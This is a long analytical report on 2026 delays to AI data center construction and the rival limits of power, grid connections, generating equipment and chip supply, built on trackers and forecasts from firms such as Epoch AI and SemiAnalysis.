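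These figures are hard to reconcile. If 30 to 50% of the 16 GW is late, 8 to 11 GW would still open in 2026. But only 5 GW was under construction in February, and by Sightline's build times, nothing started later could open by December. Either Sightline's forecast was too optimistic or its count missed a lot of construction.

Other counts suggest that it missed some. Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, written for the research firm BloombergNEF, reports that more than 23 GW of data center capacity was under construction worldwide, though this includes ordinary data centers and sites due in later years. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five largest AI sites alone added about 3 GW of IT power between the end of 2025 and late November 2026.

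Even Sightline's pessimistic case is compatible with rapid growth, because Sightline measures how far companies fall short of their own plans, which were extremely ambitious. Latitude Media reports that the planned 16 GW was nearly three times what companies had built in 2025. If half of it came late, they would still open over 40% more capacity than in 2025. If 30% came late, they would open about twice as much as in 2025.

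*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how Bloomberg used Sightline's American figures in April and other outlets then reported that half of the year's data centers had been delayed or canceled. Sightline had found only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The figures appeared again in July in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026). That article attributes them to a firm called Currence, but the 777 projects, 190 GW, 16 GW and 5 GW are identical to Sightline's February numbers. Because the July figures are not a new measurement, they don't show whether delays got worse during the spring.

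The general scale of the problem is better supported. Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026) reports that SynMax, a firm that analyzes satellite images, judged nearly 40% of American projects due in 2026 to be at risk of finishing more than three months late. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects Sightline expected in 2025 were late, and that developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%.

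#### The count of 47 projects

At least 47 large American data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, according to RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation. Many news outlets have reported this number, which they took from an October 18 Financial Times report. *미국 데이터센터 47건 차질…"AI 인프라 붐 균열*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's account of that report, adds that RegLayer called the count conservative because it covered only the largest projects.

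A wider count by the research firm Data Center Watch is much higher, with at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Neither total can be converted into lost computing capacity, because both count projects equally regardless of how long they are delayed or when they were due to open.

### Speculative projects and serious ones

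Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts of data center construction, argue that most of the capacity said to be late was never going to open in 2026. A newcomer can announce a gigawatt campus without customers, equipment or a grid connection, and building one can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. Energy Abundance, for example, announced a 5 GW "Data City" with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of work.

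SemiAnalysis had left such projects out of its near-term forecasts. Over six months, its estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other firms build and lease out. SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to criticize rival estimates, and its small revisions show only that construction matched its own expectations, which were lower than the developers' promises. But SemiAnalysis and Sightline agree on which companies are late, since Sightline's analyst told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer ones.

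These newcomers matter to AI developers, who rent from them. Core Scientific, a less experienced developer, was supposed to deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, much of it in Denton, Texas. Satellite images from late October showed several buildings there without chillers, and Core Scientific missed the deadline. Experienced builders also miss deadlines. QTS announced nearly 5 GW of projects after January 2024, and about a quarter of that capacity was still under construction after the promised completion date of late 2025.

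### What causes the delays

No tracker has measured how much of the delay comes from each cause. Sightline blames power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition together, but individual cases show that these causes delay projects in different ways.

Grid connections can cause the longest waits. Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) puts connection queues at five to seven years in key markets, and Knuhtsen and colleagues give seven to ten years for several American metropolitan areas. The cloud company Nscale, for example, expected a grid connection for its data center in Loughton, near London, by the end of 2026. When it emerged that power might not arrive until the 2030s, Microsoft dropped its plan to finance a supercomputer there, according to *AI miała być żyłą złota* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Waits this long would almost stop growth if every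 developer had to join the queue, but many now build power plants at their own sites.

Electrical equipment is also slow to arrive. Rystad Energy reports waits of more than 160 weeks, or about three years, for transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity a site receives. Developers can shorten the resulting delay to a project by ordering early. The leading companies now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. This favors rich companies, so the shortage mostly affects small developers and probably has less effect on the most capable models.

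Other delays have little to do with the supply of electricity. A New Jersey developer, DataOne, promised the first 50 MW of a site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, but the work took 10 or 11. Late deliveries added two months, and fitting the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the building. Core Scientific attributed delays at Denton to permits, bad weather and changes to Nvidia's chip designs. Some newer cloud companies also struggled to borrow money in the autumn of 2026, which would delay their sites even if power were plentiful.

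### OpenAI's Stargate sites

Stargate, a group of data centers that OpenAI is developing with Oracle, SoftBank and others, is the most important test of whether a leading developer keeps to its plans. Its flagship site in Abilene, Texas, has grown from 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025 to just over 1 million in late November 2026, making it the second-largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity.

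The rest of the program has gone less well. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that the partners halted planned sites in Britain and Norway and decided against expanding Abilene. Oracle had already postponed several of OpenAI's sites from 2027 to 2028. In June 2026 Epoch AI found no computing capacity yet at the sites in New Mexico, Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Milam County, Texas. It projected 310,000 H100-equivalents at Shackelford, also in Texas, in January 2027, and 2 million in the United Arab Emirates a year later.

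The New Mexico site shows how a company that avoids the grid can still have to wait for power. Oracle and its partner, STACK Infrastructure, planned two gas-fired plants there. Under their plan, each would emit slightly less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 comments, the officials postponed their decision on the application and called a public hearing. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the application and proposed fuel cells, which emit far less.

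Fuel cells still need gas, and the site had no pipeline. The state refused to let one cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review in May. Knuhtsen and colleagues then moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. In June, Oracle was still promising investors delivery in the first half of 2027. In September it warned its partners that power might be late but kept its start date, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same Financial Times report. Epoch AI expects the site to be complete, at 1.75 GW, in 2028. If SemiAnalysis is right, the delay is about two years, and emissions rules, land rights and the missing pipeline together caused it.

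While it waits, OpenAI can use Microsoft's data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin, among others. Another company may also take over a site that one developer gives up. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of an expansion at Abilene and projects that it will reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027.

### Local opposition and the November elections

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. More than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce temporary bans or other restrictions during the year, according to Financial Times research cited in Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. Residents complain about electricity bills, water use and secrecy.

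In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues thought that opposition to data centers mattered little. At least 12 states had considered bills for a moratorium, a temporary freeze on new permits, but the measures mostly covered places where developers did not want to build. The four Indiana counties that had adopted moratoriums had no data centers. Maine had less than 5 MW of data center capacity planned when its legislature passed the first statewide ban, which the governor vetoed. When a town rejected a serious project, the developer usually moved it elsewhere.

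The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 provided evidence against that view. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A developer can avoid one hostile county, but moving is harder when voters almost everywhere oppose data centers. In a national survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area.

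After the elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Texas and Ohio matter more to AI than Maine does, since they have 22 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. But 191 GW is roughly ten times the AI capacity the United States had at the end of 2025, and developers would never have built most of it by 2030. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible. If that share applied to Orennia's total, about 67 GW of credible projects would be at risk. Such totals can be greatly inflated. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW of large users, nearly five times the state's record demand.

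Projects at risk may still be built, and the elections came too late to affect much of what will open in the next year or so, because those sites already have permits and many have buildings. New restrictions would mainly stop developers from starting the sites they want to open from 2028 onward. Opposition could therefore cause longer delays than late equipment, because a county may keep refusing a project long after a delayed transformer would have arrived.

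### Comparing planned sites with the trend

The best available test for a slowdown is whether planned sites are large enough to keep the record for largest site growing at its past rate. In its June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. It expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. A Google site called Goodnight would reach 2 million in October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, would reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

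The trend that Epoch AI fitted to all ten earlier records reaches 5.2 million in January 2028, above the planned 3.7 million. If the record instead doubled every seven months from Colossus 2's 1.1 million in July 2026, it would reach about 6.5 million by January 2028. That figure exaggerates the shortfall because Colossus 2 was unusually large for its date, when the trend was at only 880,000.

The plans have also changed. Colossus 2 has already grown to 1.475 million, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects 1.8 million in the first quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) raises Hyperion's projected size to 4.1 million in the first quarter of 2028. The table compares these updates and the June projections for two other sites with the fitted trend.

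| Date | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | Fitted trend | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2, 1.5 million | 1.4 million | None |
| January to March 2027 | Colossus 2, 1.8 million | 1.6 to 2.1 million | 0 to 2 |
| October 2027 | Goodnight, 2.0 million | 3.9 million | 7 |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids, 3.5 million | 4.5 million | 2.5 |
| January to March 2028 | Meta Hyperion, 4.1 million | 5.2 to 7.0 million | 2.5 to 5.5 |

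There was no slowdown through November 2026. Planned sites then fall behind the trend for most of 2027 and make up part of the gap at the end of the year. The remaining gap in early 2028 might be ordinary variation. Epoch AI's 90% range for January runs from about 3.6 million to 7.6 million. Hyperion would fall within the range if it opened on January 1, but below it if it opened at the end of March, when the bottom of the range is about 4.7 million. The plans imply that the record will double every 9 to 11 months from now until early 2028, rather than every seven.

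Planned power falls further behind its trend. If the record for IT power kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's current 1.25 GW, it would pass 2.26 GW in August 2027. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach that size in the second quarter of 2028, about 8 to 11 months later. Epoch AI had expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater by September 2027. A site of the same size finished by then would have kept the record close to its trend, so most of the projected shortfall comes from a delay at one site.

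Delays hold back the record for computing capacity less than the record for power, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Hyperion should have 2.8 times the computing capacity that Colossus 2 has today, with 1.3 times the power. That projection assumes that Meta can get enough of the newest chips, so a shortage could reduce Hyperion's capacity even if the power arrived on time.

These comparisons could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and a company that broke ground early in 2027 could conceivably overtake Hyperion if it built as fast as xAI did. But Epoch AI considers planned sites more likely to be late than early, and QTS, which is supposed to bring the record back toward the trend in November 2027, has missed deadlines before.

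A delay of a few months at the largest site would also set back a developer's total compute by less than that, because none of the leading companies relies on a single site. According to Epoch AI's June data, Anthropic uses six, including New Carlisle and part of Colossus 2.

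## Faster ways to get power, and what they cost

Many of the delays in the construction records were waits for a grid connection, a transformer or a permit. Epoch AI forecasts that power problems will add months to construction, not years. It assumes that AI developers can pay more to avoid such waits, because electricity is a small part of a data center's cost.

### What speed is worth

In Epoch AI's model, a data center with 1 GW of computing hardware, all recent Nvidia servers, costs $8.5 billion a year when the price of the servers and buildings is spread over their working lives. Servers account for 60% of that and energy for about 7%, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to a breakdown by the analysis firm theCUBE Research. If the price of power doubled, the yearly costs would change as follows.

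| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | At 8.34 cents per kWh | At double the price |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Buildings and everything else except energy | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Total | $8.5 billion | $9.1 billion |

Doubling the price of power raises the total cost by 7%, and tripling it by 14%, but delay is more expensive. If the site is finished but has no power, its idle servers and buildings cost about $150 million a week, so four weeks of delay cost as much as doubling the price of power for a year. A developer who knows that power will be late can postpone buying the servers, but then loses whatever they would have earned. Phillips-Robins estimates in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that opening a 100 MW American data center a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over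 the life of the site. At that rate, delaying a 1 GW site by a year costs about as much as doubling the price of its power for eight years.

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) make a more aggressive version of the argument for SemiAnalysis in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* They estimate that a private power plant for a 1 GW site costs about $5 billion and that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. The plant would then pay for itself in under three weeks. This is a best case, because compute used for research earns nothing directly and few companies could find enough customers to use a gigawatt at such prices.

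theCUBE Research calls the 7% figure a trap, partly because the enormous cost of the chips makes energy look trivial. This is a fair warning to a company budgeting for its electricity. But for a developer deciding what to pay for speed, the cost of the chips is what matters, because they are what would otherwise stand idle.

The cost comparison therefore shows that developers are willing to pay to get power sooner, but they can do so only if someone is able to sell it to them.

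### Why the grid is slow

Before a new data center or power plant can join an American grid, the grid operator simulates how it would change the flow of power at times of peak demand. If the simulation shows an overloaded line or transformer, the utility has to upgrade it. The applicant receives a cost estimate, decides whether to continue, waits for another study of the physical connection, and signs an agreement. The utility starts building only after the agreement is signed. Works in Progress reports that for power plants that signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. The median wait for a connection was 55 months that year, up from less than 20 months in 2005. Data centers have a separate queue that works similarly.

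Joining the queue costs almost nothing, so developers file speculative requests and ask to connect the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of later projects, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. In Texas, the queue of large users, mostly data centers, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW by January 2026, according to the IEA's special report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026).

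Building the grid connection also takes time. The wait for transformers is about three years, and some connections also need new transmission lines, which the IEA estimated in 2025 take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. A connection can therefore take up to ten years, while the data center itself takes one or two.

Paying more does little to shorten the wait for a connection study, since most grids take requests in the order they arrive. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast track, which would let a developer with chips ready to install outbid one with only a plan. Some grid operators have created fast tracks, but they choose projects with a scoring system that doesn't count bids. For now, a developer in a hurry has to find a way to avoid the queue.

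### Gas plants at the data center

On-site generation is the most common way to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The developer builds a gas-fired power plant next to the data center and uses it permanently or until the grid connection is ready. When xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW, so the company brought in 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky cites xAI's opening of a 140 MW data center in 122 days as evidence that companies can add power very quickly.

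Permissive rules helped xAI repeat this on a larger scale. It put the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, which let the turbines run without an air permit for up to 12 months because they counted as temporary. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant there with 41 turbines.

#### The wait for turbines

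A developer ordering a large gas turbine in 2026 may have to wait about five years. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, orders rose 70% in 2025, and the leading manufacturers can build only 50 to 60 GW a year. Holbrook and colleagues report that the first open delivery slots are now after 2030.

In December 2025 Epoch AI was more optimistic. It added up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest manufacturers, and got more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, twice what it expected American AI to need. But those turbines are for customers worldwide, and the United States provided only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens'. Epoch AI acknowledged it did not know how much of the total would go to AI, and suggested that AI companies could buy other customers' orders.

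Holbrook and colleagues describe a market in delivery slots, where one buyer paid 16% above the manufacturer's fixed price, or 46% with all costs included, to get a turbine years earlier. On the cost figures above, a developer can easily afford such a premium. The purchase doesn't create another turbine, so whoever sold the slot has to wait or go without. AI developers as a group can still gain by buying slots from others, because most turbines go to other buyers. US companies ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, and Spencer and Singh could trace only about 10% of that directly to data centers.

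In December 2025, Epoch AI put the wait for small turbines at 18 to 24 months, compared with 36 to 48 months for large, more efficient plants. With those waits, a developer who ordered small turbines at the start of a project would have had power anywhere from on time to a year late.

Since then, orders have moved toward piston engines, which are similar to those in ships and trucks and which electric utilities rarely buy. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts in 2025, and 22 a year later. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to increase production from 3.5 GW a year to about 10 GW by 2030. This is good evidence for Epoch AI's view that high prices lead to new supply, even when the preferred machine has sold out.

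#### Why a 1 GW site needs more than 1 GW of generators

Data centers usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. If a 1 GW site had ten turbines of 100 MW, each available 95% of the time and failing independently, all ten would be working only 60% of the time, so the site would need spares. Spencer and Singh calculate that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, and possibly more. A gas pipeline failure would stop all the turbines at once, including the spares, so some sites also need stored fuel.

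The spare turbines make on-site power expensive. Spencer and Singh estimate that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. In the 1 GW example, switching to on-site gas at that price would add $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year, or 8 to 12% of the total cost. Few developers would accept a long delay to avoid that extra cost.

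AI also puts unusual strain on a private power plant because thousands of chips can start or stop work at the same moment. At one training site, demand rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, which is faster than a turbine can respond. xAI had to add 150 MW of batteries at its first Memphis site because swings in demand were wearing out the generators.

#### From orders to working plants

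In early 2026, developers were planning more than 100 GW of gas plants to serve data centers directly, most of them in the United States. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to check 63 of these plants, totaling 50 GW. In February 2026, 75% of that capacity showed no sign of construction, 10% was in site preparation, 11% had visible structures, and about 5% was complete. They project 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, which would serve 9 to 20 GW of data center demand after subtracting spare generators. In the United States, on-site gas would cover only 6 to 13% of the growth in data center capacity.

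Holbrook and colleagues expect much more. By September 2026 they had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed between April and June, after the IEA published its projection. They expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of computing hardware at the end of 2026, and they expect this figure to at least double every year for several years. If it doubled each year until the end of 2030, it would reach 48 GW, more than twice the top of the IEA's range.

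The order count is stronger evidence than a list of announcements because buyers have paid deposits. But SemiAnalysis sells this data to investors, and its article describes buyers who ordered turbines without a site for them. An order also doesn't guarantee a permit or a gas supply. A plant that runs all year and emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a fairly clean rate, reaches the 250-ton limit for stricter federal review at about 259 MW. A gigawatt plant must therefore go through that review, emit much less per kilowatt-hour, or use fuel cells.

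Oracle's site in New Mexico shows that even fuel cells may not be enough to get power quickly. The state's supreme court halted the proceedings on the site's air permit in August 2026, and the pipeline company has postponed gas delivery from August 2026 to February 2027. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas later, in April or May 2027, and full power in mid-2028. Several approvals were still outstanding at that point.

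Other projects have moved faster. In September OpenAI was about to start up its site in Shackelford County, Texas, which has 1.4 GW of computing hardware and no grid connection. More than 500 piston engines with a combined capacity of over 2.1 GW will supply it. Less than a year earlier, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

The IEA doubts that on-site gas will be faster than the grid for the industry as a whole, because equipment, permits and pipelines also involve waits. But it clearly can be faster for a well-funded developer that places an early order.

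### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

A grid has to meet the year's highest demand, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data center that agreed to use less power in the busiest hours could run on this spare capacity, without waiting for new power plants or, in many cases, new lines. Engineers call such a data center a flexible load.

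A 2025 study by Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could accept about 76 GW of new demand on these terms if the new users cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. In practice the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours, so an average cut would be about a quarter of a site's demand. For the 1 GW site in the example, 0.25% of the yearly cost is $21 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of a delay.

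The study also shows why this remedy works less well as more developers use it. The grids would have room for 76 GW if users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, and 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. Adding the last 50 GW therefore requires every user to cut four times as much, because more hours of the year become busy as flexible users fill the spare capacity. These totals are also national, so a developer can use only the share that local power lines can deliver.

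Few data centers offer flexibility, even though it seems cheap, partly because grid rules rarely reward it. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that electricity markets can pay power plants to produce less when there is too much power, but have no framework for paying large users to consume less when there is too little. Grid operators also tend to assume in their studies that every data center will draw its full power when demand peaks, so a developer who promises to cut back may wait as long as one who does not.

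The promise to cut demand also has to be credible, because a grid operator that relies on it risks a blackout if the data center's owner decides a training run is too valuable to interrupt. PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed letting data centers avoid certain charges if they accepted cuts in emergencies, and making the cuts compulsory if too few volunteered. Data center companies complained that PJM was singling them out for worse service, and utilities questioned whether it had the authority.

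The technical obstacles look smaller. Large training runs already stop and restart when chips fail, so developers know how to save progress and resume. Google has agreed to cut demand at sites in Indiana and Tennessee, and Texas requires such cuts as a condition of some connections. By May 2026, Texas had approved two arrangements in which a data center takes power directly from an existing plant. In both, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power when the grid operator asks, and the plant then has 30 minutes to send its full output to the grid.

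These early efforts are small compared with 76 GW, and Epoch AI itself warns that nobody has tried flexible load at close to that scale. Still, flexible load is the only large remedy that needs little new equipment, and regulators could make it available faster than manufacturers could build turbines with the same capacity.

### Solar power and nuclear reactors

Solar panels are not in short supply. American factories could make 55 GW of them a year by mid-2025, more than the roughly 40 GW the country installed in 2024. At the 2024 pace, the United States would add 200 GW in five years. Because panels produce nothing at night and little on dark days, Epoch AI divides this by five, estimating that it could power about 40 GW of data centers.

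The quickest way to use solar power would be to build it beside the data center with batteries and some gas backup, and never connect to the grid. Epoch AI cites a proposal which estimated that such sites in the American Southwest would take about two years to build and could total more than 1,000 GW. With 5 GW of panels, a 1 GW data center would need about 150 square kilometers of land, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. Batteries would have to power it through the night, but most of today's systems run down after a few hours.

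Off-grid solar can also make short circuits harder to detect. Circuit breakers trip when they sense the surge of current that a short circuit causes. A spinning generator can produce five to ten times its normal current in a short circuit, but the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries limit the surge to 1.2 to 2 times normal. At a site without spinning generators, the breakers may not trip. Engineers can solve this with extra equipment, but at the end of 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned gigawatt data center that would run mainly on solar. For now, solar is more useful to data centers that can fall back on the grid or on gas.

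Nuclear power suits data centers well because reactors run day and night, but very little new capacity will arrive before 2030. Microsoft has agreed to buy about 835 MW from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. As of early 2026, the owner planned to restart it in 2027. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 MW from Pennsylvania's Susquehanna plant, which was already running. That deal gives Amazon reliable power but adds none to the grid, so other customers will need power from elsewhere.

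Technology companies have also signed agreements for small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The planned capacity grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW about a year later, though many of the agreements are not firm orders. Spencer and Singh expect the first reactors to start around 2030. The reactors could greatly ease a power shortage in the mid-2030s but will do almost nothing about one in 2027 or 2028.

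### Training one model at many sites

Linking several smaller sites would let a developer carry out a 10 GW training run without finding 10 GW in one place.

The usual method is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model, processes a different part of the same batch of training text, and calculates how the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change. The sites then exchange and combine their results and apply the same update to every copy. No site can start the next batch until this exchange is finished, so a slow network would leave chips idle.

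Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, works through a 10 GW example with 23 sites (a dozen in its summary), each beside an existing gas plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. About 4,800 km of optical fiber joins the sites in a ring. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters for 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites would have to exchange updates in less than about a quarter of a second per batch.

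Light needs 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km through fiber. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the time to send the data over a link that carries 6 × 10^15 bits per second is

72 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits per second) ≈ 0.19 seconds

The exchange would therefore take about 0.22 seconds in total. Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

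Developers have already split training across data centers on a smaller scale. Besides Google's runs across several sites, Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to a SemiAnalysis analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. All of these use dedicated high-speed links. Training over the ordinary internet is much harder, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that it is unlikely this decade to gather as much compute as the leading developers have.

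Epoch AI makes a strong case that the power available at one location will not limit the largest training runs. It is less convincing about power as a whole, since the 23 sites in its design need as many gigawatts in total as one large site, and each needs its own permits and grid connection. Much of the spare capacity is also spare only some of the time. The largest source in the design, the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, produces 2% of its potential output because it runs only when local demand peaks. A data center that relied on it would have to cut its own use at those times, or the local grid would need another plant. Epoch AI uses these plants to show how much capacity is idle, and does not expect these particular ones to be available.

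### Data centers in orbit

Satellites can collect sunlight almost without interruption and need no grid connection, but orbital data centers are still experimental. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100, while Epoch AI's multi-site design would use about 370,000 newer and faster chips for each gigawatt. Google announced plans in 2025 to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Its researchers thought launch prices might fall enough by the mid-2030s to make the cost comparable to that of power on the ground. Unless launches become cheaper much sooner, orbital data centers will not relieve a power shortage this decade.

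### When every developer buys at once

Epoch AI adds the remedies together and concludes that American AI will probably have enough power until 2030. Flexible load could provide 76 GW, solar about 40 GW, and gas tens of gigawatts more, against an expected need of about 100 GW. The total is comfortably above that need, but developers would have to share some of the capacity it includes. For example, the idle gas plants in the multi-site design are part of the same spare capacity that makes flexible load possible, so a developer who uses one leaves less of the other.

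The remedies also compete for equipment and workers. A private power plant needs transformers and switchgear, often the same types the data center needs. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is becoming a greater obstacle than the generators. SemiAnalysis projects that the American data center industry will be short 288,000 workers in 2027, with electricians the largest group on site. Piston engines avoid the wait for turbines but need many electricians, so a developer who installs them may slow work on the building next door. Higher wages can attract workers from other industries, but training new ones takes years. Prefabrication helps sooner, because moving electrical and mechanical work into a factory reduces labor at the site by about 63%.

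Large developers are still in the best position because they can pay deposits early. But when they outbid utilities for scarce equipment, they may delay new power plants that would ease the strain on the grid for everyone.

The amount of on-site power that opens will show whether these shortages delay AI developers by months or longer. If the IEA is right that on-site power will cover at most 13% of the growth in American data centers, nearly all the rest will depend on the grid, where projects not already far along in the queue will wait several years. If developers install all 75 GW of the equipment that Holbrook and colleagues count, it could serve 44 to 58 GW of demand after allowing for spares, about half of what Epoch AI expects American AI to need in 2030. If SemiAnalysis's forecast is right, on-site plants will be powering at least 6 GW of computing hardware by the end of 2027.

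## Chips, memory and money as rival limits

Generators and grid connections add compute only if a developer also has chips to run and money to pay for them. The compute a developer can add in a year is the smallest of three amounts:

new compute = minimum of (what new power can run, what new chips can do, what the developer can afford)

A power shortage therefore causes delay only when chips and money would have allowed faster growth. In the earlier example, a power limit that cut compute growth from 2.8 to 2.1 times a year delayed a tenfold increase by ten months. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chips could not have grown faster than that, the tenfold increase would have taken 2.5 years even with unlimited power, and the power shortage would have added only seven months. If chip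 supply also grew 2.1 times a year, the power shortage would add no delay. Chip sales are an imperfect measure of how fast supply could have grown, because some buyers may have ordered fewer chips when they lacked the power to run them.

Whether power or chips limit AI depends on which runs out first, and growth rates alone can't show that. A Stanford course page calls energy the weakest link because energy capacity grows by 15% a year and chip production by 45%. But AI uses a small part of the world's electricity, so its power supply can grow much faster than the total, and so far it has.

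### Making, packaging and feeding a chip

An AI chip combines parts from different factories. A chip factory, or fab, prints the circuits that do the arithmetic onto silicon wafers, then cuts the wafers into pieces called logic dies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies. Memory makers stack layers of memory to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging then joins the logic and memory on a silicon base with thousands of fine wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

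Memory matters most in inference. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again. Chips with slow memory therefore spend much of the time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Each step requires reading 500 GB, though one reading can serve hundreds of users at once.

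The scarcest inputs to AI chips in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Logic fabs were busy too, but Epoch AI considers logic a softer constraint because AI companies could outbid other customers for it. There were few other customers to outbid for packaging and HBM, so getting more of either required new production lines.

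TSMC expanded its packaging capacity quickly, from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. From early 2024 to late 2025, packaging fell from 19% to 15% of spending on AI chip components, while memory rose from 52% to 63%, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that memory became harder to buy than packaging, although newer chips also contain more memory.

By 2026 logic chips were also in short supply. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes a tight supply of 3-nanometer wafers, which the newest AI chips use, and a chronic shortage of chip-packaging capacity that sent orders to TSMC's competitors. AI agents add to the demand on TSMC because they also need many ordinary processors, most of which TSMC makes.

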